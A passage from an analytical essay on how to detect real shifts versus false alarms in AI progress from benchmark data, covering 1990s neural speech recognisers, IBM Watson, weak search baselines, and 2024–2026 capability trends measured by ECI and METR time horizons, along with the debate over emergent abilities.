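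Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster had found signs of this narrowing earlier. Their 2021 paper *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* reports that researchers on most machine learning tasks were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses in their study.

Few people work on improving a neglected method, so its scores rise slowly, which seems to justify the neglect. Morgan described something like this in speech recognition. By 2000, almost everyone was refining Gaussian mixtures, for example by adapting them to each speaker. These refinements didn't transfer easily to neural networks, and only a few groups still used networks for large vocabularies, so those groups could hardly keep up.

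A benchmark record can hide a shift when nearly all the entries use one method and have similar scores. A reader could count the teams working on each method and compare that number with how fast the method's scores improve. If two small groups improve a method as fast as fifty teams improve the leading one, the small groups' method deserves attention even if it ranks tenth.

Shared benchmarks can also speed up a shift once it has started. Koch and Peterson write in their subtitle that benchmarking "set the stage for the deep learning revolution", and most ImageNet entrants switched to deep networks within about a year of AlexNet's win. If benchmarks delay a new method's first good result and then help it spread, they shorten the lead time, because the warning comes later and the field notices the shift sooner.

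### Researchers stop once they have the record

In his essay *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt asks why results on ImageNet improved fairly smoothly instead of in larger steps, given that only about ten important advances were behind them. He attributes this partly to growing computing power. He also suspects that researchers improve a system until it beats the record, then stop and publish.

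His example is batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range during training. Removing it would badly hurt many later networks, but when Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, they lowered the best ImageNet error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Its importance was much clearer from training time, since they matched an earlier network's accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps.

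Greenblatt's explanation is plausible but thinly supported, because he is guessing at the researchers' motives. By 2015 there also wasn't much room left for improvement on ImageNet, and some of the remaining errors were mistakes in the labels. He mentions one probable exception, ResNet, a very deep network that beat the record by a wide margin. Commenters on the essay objected that such incentives add more results to the curve without preventing jumps. One pointed out that a technology's first few innovations tend to be abrupt, as with the first aeroplanes, while airliners now improve modestly from year to year. The smoothing is therefore probably strongest on crowded benchmarks where the main method is already mature.

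A new method can bring a major change even if it first breaks a record by a small margin. In 2014, neural translation beat the English–French record by half a BLEU point. To check for such a change, a reader can see whether the same method soon breaks the record again, and compare how much training time and data the old and new methods need to reach the same score.

### Neural speech recognisers in the 1990s

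Bourlard and Morgan began working together in 1988 on recognisers that used a neural network instead of Gaussian mixtures. People call such systems hybrids because they keep the hidden Markov model. The Switchboard system of 2011 had the same basic design.

The early reports were encouraging. Bourlard and Morgan report in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* that, in some controlled tests, simple hybrids were at least as accurate as ordinary recognisers and needed less memory and processing power to run. A Cambridge group led by Tony Robinson built ABBOT, a hybrid with a recurrent network. *Recent improvements to the Abbot large vocabulary CSR system* reports that it performed well with far fewer parameters than comparable systems. Renals says hybrids of the 1990s roughly matched the old method on recordings of people reading from the Wall Street Journal.

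A reader in 1994 could have tested this enthusiasm against NIST's results. In one part of the 1993 test, entrants had to recognise read sentences with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. NIST required a standard language model and about 7,200 standard training sentences, so that comparisons between groups would be fair. Cambridge's neural system had a word error rate of 13.5%. The best system, from another Cambridge group that used the old method, had 8.7%. With the same training material, the neural system therefore made about 55% more errors. (When entrants could use any training material and language model, the best error rate fell to 4.9%.)

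Renals says the hybrids made more errors than the old method on two harder tasks, news broadcasts and phone conversations. *Transcription of Broadcast Television and Radio News*, by Cook, Kershaw and colleagues, reports that ABBOT had an overall error rate of 34.7% in the 1996 news test, with 25.8% on speech in a quiet studio and 40.4% on speech over the telephone. The same kind of model had an error rate of only 16.2% on studio speech in the practice recordings, so a reader who saw only that score would have expected much better results than ABBOT got in the official test. Cook and colleagues think the official recordings contained more conversational speech, which may explain the gap.

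Renals lists several causes of the hybrids' weakness. A typical network had one output per speech sound and didn't account for how neighbouring sounds change it, the methods for adapting networks to a speaker were poor, and training was slow and hard to divide among computers. Morgan's group knew that the neighbouring sounds mattered, but a network with thousands of outputs didn't seem sensible with the data and computers they had. They split the calculation into smaller networks, which failed for the first six months and then worked after colleagues at SRI helped. A later Carnegie Mellon system extended this method much further and performed about as well as its rivals, but it was so complicated that few people adopted the idea.

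Comparing a 1990s network with one from 2011 gives a rough estimate of how far the hybrids were from success. Renals describes a 1990s network with 234 inputs, one hidden layer of 4,000 units and 54 outputs, for a total of about 1.15 million adjustable weights. The Switchboard network of 2011 had about 45 million, roughly 40 times as many. It also learned from 309 hours of speech, about 20 times as much as the 7,200 sentences of 1993. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of data, so the later network needed about 800 times as much. If computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, an 800-fold increase takes about 14 to 19 years, which points to a date between 2008 and 2012. This estimate relies on hindsight, because nobody in 1993 knew that a factor of 800 would be enough or that deeper networks would help.

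With a ten-year limit, the hybrids count as a false alarm even though their central idea eventually won, because the shift began some 15 years later. Someone who bet on neural speech recognition in 1993 would have been right about the method but far too early. The best check at the time was whether the hybrids kept up as the tasks got harder, and they didn't. A reader who wanted to know when to look again could have tracked how accuracy changed with the size of the network and the amount of training speech. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues (1999) studied this on news broadcasts in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*.

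### IBM Watson, 2011

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson finished with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. Many viewers reasonably saw this as the start of a new era for machines that answer questions, and IBM soon promoted Watson as a tool for doctors.

Watson combined more than a hundred techniques for analysing the clue, searching stored documents for possible answers, and scoring the evidence for each answer. A core team of about 20 researchers had worked on it for several years.

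Watson's design didn't become the standard for question answering, which moved to neural networks and then to general language models. In medicine, auditors found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had spent about $62 million on a Watson project that was never used with patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022.

There were reasons to be cautious about Watson's *Jeopardy!* win in 2011. It was one televised match, and no other team had entered a machine. The yearly question-answering contest at TREC, NIST's conference on text retrieval, had ended in 2007, so no current ranking compared Watson with its rivals. The format also suited Watson, because most *Jeopardy!* answers are titles of Wikipedia articles and Watson could press the buzzer with more consistent timing than a person.

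Watson's quiz win didn't show how much work it would need to do well at something else, which was the most useful thing to know. If each new subject required months of engineering, the win was little evidence that Watson would do well in medicine. An independent test of the unchanged system on medical questions would have been far more informative than a second quiz match. AlphaGo also won a famous televised match, but by then several groups had published Go programs that used neural networks, and those programs had public ratings.

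### Search results that didn't add up

Search engine researchers test their systems on standard collections of documents and queries, many of them from TREC. People judge which documents answer each query, and a system scores higher if it ranks those documents near the top. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Timothy Armstrong, Alistair Moffat, William Webber and Justin Zobel, 2009) examined gains on these collections published from 1998 to 2008. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but the study found little evidence that search had improved over the decade.

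The papers had mostly compared their new methods with weak baselines (the older systems that a new one has to beat). Many baselines scored below the median system from the original TREC contest, and only a handful of the new results beat the contest's best automatic system. Suppose the best contest system scored 0.30, and three papers improve different baselines from 0.20 to 0.22, 0.21 to 0.24, and 0.22 to 0.25. All three gains may be real, but the best score is still 0.30. The techniques may also fix the same mistakes, and combining them would then give much less than the sum of their gains.

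A reader could have seen this by plotting the actual scores on each collection instead of the percentage improvements. Armstrong and his co-authors proposed a public database of results to make such comparisons routine.

The same problem came back with neural networks. In 2018, Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo argued in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that many neural search models had outperformed only weak baselines. He limited this claim to cases with little training data, which included most academic collections. The next year, Wei Yang, Kuang Lu, Peilin Yang and Lin examined papers that used Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles. They found no upward trend in scores, and the best results were about ten years old. They then used five neural models to reorder the results of a strong traditional system, and only one improved them significantly.

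By then a much stronger neural method had arrived. In January 2019, Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho used BERT, a language model Google pretrained on a large amount of text, to reorder search results. Their system beat the previous best score on MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries, by 27%. BERT-based systems soon improved on the old Robust04 records too, and that December Lin published *The Neural Hype, Justified!*, which he called a recantation.

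Lin's doubts about the earlier models were mostly right, but someone who applied them to all neural search would have dismissed a real shift just as it began. Checking whether a model improved a strong baseline worked in both cases, since most of the earlier models failed to do so and BERT did so by a wide margin.

### Traces and checks

The first six rows of this table concern shifts that a reader might miss, and the last three concern false alarms.

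| Cause | Trace in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Years of tuning favour the old method | The new method ranks low, or ties with less data or fewer parts | Compare both with the same training data and surrounding parts |
| The series has ended | Years without any entries | Date the last point and look for newer systems run on the old test |
| The task keeps getting harder | Similar scores on a succession of different tasks | Run a current system on the old material |
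| The rules exclude what the new method needs | The new method is absent, or appears only inside the old one | Read the rules and system descriptions, and find scores from outside the contest |
| Everyone works on one method | Nearly all entries are of one kind, with similar scores | Compare each method's progress with the number of people working on it |
| Researchers stop once they have the record | A narrow first record, then several more by the same method | Compare training time and data at equal scores |
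| The new method works only on easier tasks | Good scores on controlled tests and worse ones on harder material | See whether it keeps up with the old method as the task gets harder |
| A showpiece win | One entrant, one event and no repeat | Look for independent tests and try the system unchanged on another task |
| Weak baselines | Many reported gains while the best score stays flat | Compare with the best earlier score, and add the new method to a strong system |

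## Detecting a change of pace in today's capability trends

Tests for language models usually saturate too quickly to build up records as long as CASP's or the chess lists'. Analysts therefore join many short records into one long trend and look for a change in its slope. The full routine has five steps:

1. Join the short-lived benchmarks into a single scale.
2. Fit a trend using only the results available on a given date, and compare its predictions with later results.
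3. Decide beforehand how large a change in slope counts as an alarm.
4. Run the same procedure on artificial data in which the pace never changes, to find out how often it raises a false alarm.
5. Combine the false alarm rate with the chance of a speed-up before the alarm, which gives the probability that the alarm is real.

### One scale from many tests

Anson Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked through most of these steps in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

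score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3. Models with capabilities of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 score 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. Each model is half a unit more capable than the one before, but the gains in score shrink from 32 points to 13 and then 4. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would think progress was slowing. On a harder test with a difficulty of 3.5 and the same α, the improvement from 3 to 3.5 raises the score from 18% to 50%.

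Scores from models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other, so a 2023 model tested only on the easy one and a 2025 model tested only on the hard one can be placed on the same scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula determines only the differences between values on the scale, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large collection of puzzles like the Winograd schemas in Yudkowsky's anecdote.

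Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

A single number can't describe all of a model's skills. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one with images. The formula also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly every model still scores close to zero on them.

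### False alarms on artificial data

To test whether they could detect a change of pace, Ho and colleagues generated scores for a series of imaginary models in which capability suddenly started to rise two, four or eight times as fast. A program then fitted two straight lines to the best models and estimated the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes. It counted a speed-up as detected if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

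With moderate noise, the program detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The program also raised many false alarms. On artificial data without any speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. This is probably because a few strong models released close together look like a steeper trend, and a program that can put the breakpoint anywhere has many chances to find such a cluster.

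On real data, the best fit had a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. This 1.95-fold speed-up fell just short of the 2-fold threshold for an alarm, but the difference is too small to mean anything. The team fitted the trend in late 2025, with more than a year of results from after the breakpoint, so we can't tell from it what the program would have found in the summer of 2024.

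### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is right depends partly on how common real speed-ups are, so a 38% false alarm rate doesn't mean that 62% of alarms are right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace doubled in the period under study, and the program catches 90% of real doublings. Out of 1,000 such periods, 100 contain a doubling, and 90 of these set off the alarm. The other 900 produce 342 false alarms. Of the 432 alarms, 90 are right, or about 21%.

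The 10% and the 90% are assumptions, and the result changes considerably with the inputs:

| Chance of a speed-up before the alarm | False alarm rate | Chance after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 16% |
| 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 10% | 14% | 42% |
| 50% | 38% | 70% |

If the program raises no alarm, the chance of a doubling falls from 10% to about 2%. The lack of an alarm is therefore stronger evidence than an alarm, as long as the program does catch 90% of doublings.

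The last row of the table shows why other evidence matters so much. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reader who knew this had good reason to start with a probability well above 10%, and an alarm would then have been fairly convincing.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each model about six times on each task, and fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate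 against human time.

Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of those that take 2 hours and 10% of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon is 2 hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, and the model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person 2 hours.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model's time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It added that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, only six data points supported the faster pace, so it was quite speculative. METR revised its estimates in early 2026 using more long tasks, because most tasks in the first estimate had taken people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

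| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 and 2025, revised | 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only, revised | 3 months | 16 times |

Going from seven months to four is a 1.75-fold speed-up, close to the 1.95-fold speed-up Ho and colleagues found. The 2025 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single year.

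### Eight curves on four measures

The program could have mistaken a gradual curve for a break, because a straight line with one bend is only one possible shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight shapes. One is a single straight line, one allows a bend, and one gives reasoning models and other models separate lines. The other five, including an exponential and a hyperbola, steepen continuously.

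Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It fitted each curve to the early results, predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process until it reached the end of the record. Epoch AI judged the curves by these predictions, so a flexible curve had no advantage if it matched past results closely but predicted badly.

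On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up, and the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

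The comparison is fairer than an ordinary fit because the lines use only past data. It still involves some hindsight, since reasoning models were separated by people who already knew how well those models had done. Several of the steepening curves also predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so in April 2026 the data couldn't show whether the pace had changed once or was still rising.

Later results look more like a single change. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data up to 1 September 2026 and found that the best ECI score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was about 4.7 points above the old one. This jump equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, so a search for ten-year discontinuities would have missed it.

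These two lines also help explain why the breakpoint falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. If you extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the other line in February 2024. When the two segments of a fit must join, a jump in the data appears as an earlier bend. The April date is therefore compatible with no change in the trend until September.

Pretraining losses point to the same cause. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Their losses are almost the same, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of ECI, so most of the gap must come from something other than better pretraining.

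### From suspicion to acceptance

On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her prediction was only slightly above the long-run trend because it was unclear whether the recent pace was really faster. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

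| Date | Assessment | Months after April 2024 | Months after September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues suspect a faster pace | 11 | 6 |
| Late 2025 | Ho and colleagues estimate a 1.95-fold speed-up | About 20 | About 15 |
| January 2026 | Cotra is still unsure | 21 | 16 |
| March 2026 | Cotra revises her view | 23 | 18 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI reports a clear acceleration | 24 | 19 |

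Analysts thus first suspected the change 6 to 11 months after it happened and accepted it after about one and a half to two years, depending on which date you count from. The two to three months in the simulations look very optimistic. Nobody was running a detection program like the simulated one in 2024, and real models don't arrive on a regular schedule. But with a false alarm rate of 38%, analysts had good reason to wait for more than the first hint.

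People had noticed reasoning models themselves much sooner, because OpenAI announced them as a new kind of model. The trend added information about how much they mattered and whether the gain would last.

### Why ECI and time horizon aren't two separate witnesses

ECI and time horizon sped up at about the same time, but how much the second speedup strengthens the case for a real change depends on how often the two measures give false alarms together. If their errors were independent, the second speedup would raise the probability of a real change from 21% to 38%. If one measure always gave a false alarm when the other did, the probability would stay at 21%.

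The second case is probably closer to the truth. Both measures follow the same small group of leading models, so if three strong ones happen to come out within a few months, both trends steepen. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Some of that fit arises only because both rise over time, but it still leaves little room for time horizon to diverge from ECI. The mathematics index overlaps with ECI even more directly, because both include FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

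All three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them, so all three measures could show progress speeding up even if it hadn't sped up elsewhere. A test on different material, such as WeirdML, is a better check on these measures than another coding benchmark.

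### Do the units mean anything?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is accelerating, because no scale of capability has equal steps. A one-point gain on a benchmark might be a tiny improvement in one part of the scale and an enormous one in another, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra warmth anywhere on the thermometer. For example, if four models released a year apart have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, squaring these numbers gives 1, 4, 9 and 16. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but only the second shows acceleration.

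The ratio between two slopes stays the same whatever zero point and unit size the scale uses. It can change if the scale is stretched unevenly, which the S-shaped formula rules out only by assumption.

Time horizons are measured in units that everyone understands, but equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In these results, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improved at a constant rate would pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and its time horizon would seem to accelerate.

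This could explain a burst of progress while the best models were in that range, but not the fast growth that followed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November. The horizon doubled in a little over three months, entirely above the 30-minute mark.

### How few models decide the slope

Epoch AI fits its two trend lines to 13 reasoning models and 10 others, because it includes only models that set a record. With so few models, a single release can easily change the slope.

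Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons more than their doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks where METR had to guess the time. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but doubling times never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, the trend line shifts but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people and so underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

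Estimates of long horizons are also very imprecise. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of the tasks it was using are that long.

The choice of models has a larger effect, as a dispute about Anthropic's progress shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of ECI had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3. He adds that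 one could read the public models alone as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change of pace before or after.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data well. The distinction matters for forecasting, because after a jump the old pace may return, while a steeper slope moves further ahead of the old trend every month.

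### One company's speed-up

The best score in the industry comes from whichever company is ahead, so a change at that company looks like a change across the industry. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models that set records in Epoch AI's data. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argued that the 2024 speed-up happened only at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

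Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of this:

| Anthropic's models | ECI scores | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 119.5 to 130.0 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 130.0 to 146.9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

The pace hardly changed when reasoning models arrived, but a year later it rose by about 70%. The last row depends almost entirely on Fable 5, though. If you stop at Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier, the rate is 16 points a year instead of 22.

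If nostalgebraist is right about the two dates, the objection about units is weaker, because OpenAI's trend would have bent at an ECI score of about 130 and Anthropic's at about 147. If uneven units in the ECI scale had caused the bends, both should have appeared at the same score.

The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is still unsettled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI's own contribution to research is probably the main reason progress remains so fast, but METR's grounds for this are among the redacted parts. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic began large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's speed-up was a delayed version of the one in 2024 and needn't lead to another. If METR is right, other companies that use AI heavily in research should speed up a second time. OpenAI's future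 scores are therefore a better test of the two explanations than Anthropic's.

### The trend in late 2026

In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, the latest record was Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June. The trend line was at 162.0 on its release date, so there was no sign of a further speed-up. If the trend continues, a record model released on 3 December 2026 should score about 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. Even if the pace hasn't changed, a model should score above the interval about one time in twenty, so AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two jumps in a row seems sensible here.

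A slowdown hasn't appeared either. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted one for 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would soon use too much computing power for companies to keep expanding it as quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

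Progress on everyday work may also be slower than the trends imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI with companies' internal data on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, the internal horizons would still grow at the same pace as the extrapolated ones. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. That is better evidence against the trend, although it covers only one company for four months.

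On 5 December METR published a short note on why OpenAI's pretraining loss had departed from its trend while ECI and METR's own index, MCI, had not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

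## Tests that stay near zero and then jump

A combined index such as ECI can track steady progress because some of its tests usually distinguish between the current models, but a single hard test may miss that progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

When such a score finally moves, it can move very fast. Suppose a task takes ten steps, one mistake ruins the answer, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. To complete the task, it has to succeed ten times in a row:

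| Success per step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 97% | 9.7 | 74% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% adds about 3 points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model at 50% per step would score zero about nine times out of ten, the same as a model with no ability. Real steps aren't independent, because a model that misreads the question may get everything wrong, and one that checks its work can repair a mistake. But scores on any test that gives credit only for a complete answer follow roughly this pattern.

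### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one of its examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 137 emergent abilities in the 2022 paper's list.

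A flat score can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance without the change of architecture they had proposed, so the method had only needed a larger model.

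In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed the jumps to the scoring. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option highest. When they scored GPT-3's additions by the number of wrong digits instead, the jump became a steady improvement. They also generated more test problems, which showed that even the smallest models were sometimes right.

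Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as models grew, they gave the correct answer more probability even while their accuracy stayed near chance. However, they couldn't predict from this how large a model had to be before its accuracy rose.

Later work found jumps that a continuous score didn't remove. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random starting point. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs learned a rule that worked for longer numbers and others failed almost completely, with few in between. These two groups remained visible under a continuous score. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but a developer who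 trains only one model of each size sees a jump when a run first lands in the successful group.

This doesn't yet help much with forecasting the largest models, because nobody trains hundreds of them. But Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in an existing language model with half a billion parameters, though only after resetting its last layer to random values and retraining it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. A smoother measure gives early warning only if it also predicts when the headline score will rise.

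### The probability of the correct answer

The most direct alternative is to measure the probability a model gives the correct answer, even when it gives a wrong one more. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how closely this probability follows training compute in five model families. On a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options, as a multiple-choice test does, that share fell to about 40%. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

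Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option 20% and the strongest wrong option 15%, so it answers correctly. If a larger model gives them 30% and 35%, it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right option a higher probability. The probability of the right option can therefore rise early and smoothly, yet not be enough to predict when accuracy will improve.

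A newer approach measures how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution, for example whether the next token is among its top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the important steps. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) combined such measures to rank 18 reasoning models on held-out tests, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between predicted and actual performance. Using loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. In a separate experiment, they forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute with about half the error of existing methods.

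The solutions came from other strong language models and didn't have to be correct. But the method can't be used on problems for which neither a person nor a model can write a plausible solution, and those are the problems for which an early warning would be most useful.

### Many attempts and partial credit

A model that rarely solves a task may still solve it once in many attempts. In the ten-step example, a model at 50% per step has about a 9% chance of solving a task at least once in 100 independent attempts, and one at 70% has about a 94% chance. The 100-attempt score covers most of its range while the single-attempt score is still below 3%.

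Making many attempts at each question works best when the answers are hard to guess and easy to check, as in programming. On a question with four options, ten random guesses will include the right answer 94% of the time.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found a formula that predicts success on simple programming tasks from training compute and the number of attempts. On results they had held back, it was wrong by about 3 percentage points on average. For a single attempt, they use

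−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.3, a model with 6.7 times the compute should score about 68%. Over a range of up to 6.7 times the compute, their forecasts on twelve benchmarks were wrong by 2 points on average. But they fitted this formula only to models that were already at least 5 points above chance, so it says little about when a flat stretch will end.

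Barez and colleagues describe a related use of many attempts. Researchers measured how likely a model was to give harmful answers to a small sample of queries, then predicted the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. This method helps developers anticipate rare behaviour in an existing model, but it doesn't predict what a better model will do.

Partial-credit scores, such as counts of wrong digits, can also improve early, but they may reward something other than the ability people care about. The Brier score, a popular example, adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose a model always puts 70% on a random one of four options and 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns only to put 25% on every option, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the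 correct answer.

### Smaller models with extra training

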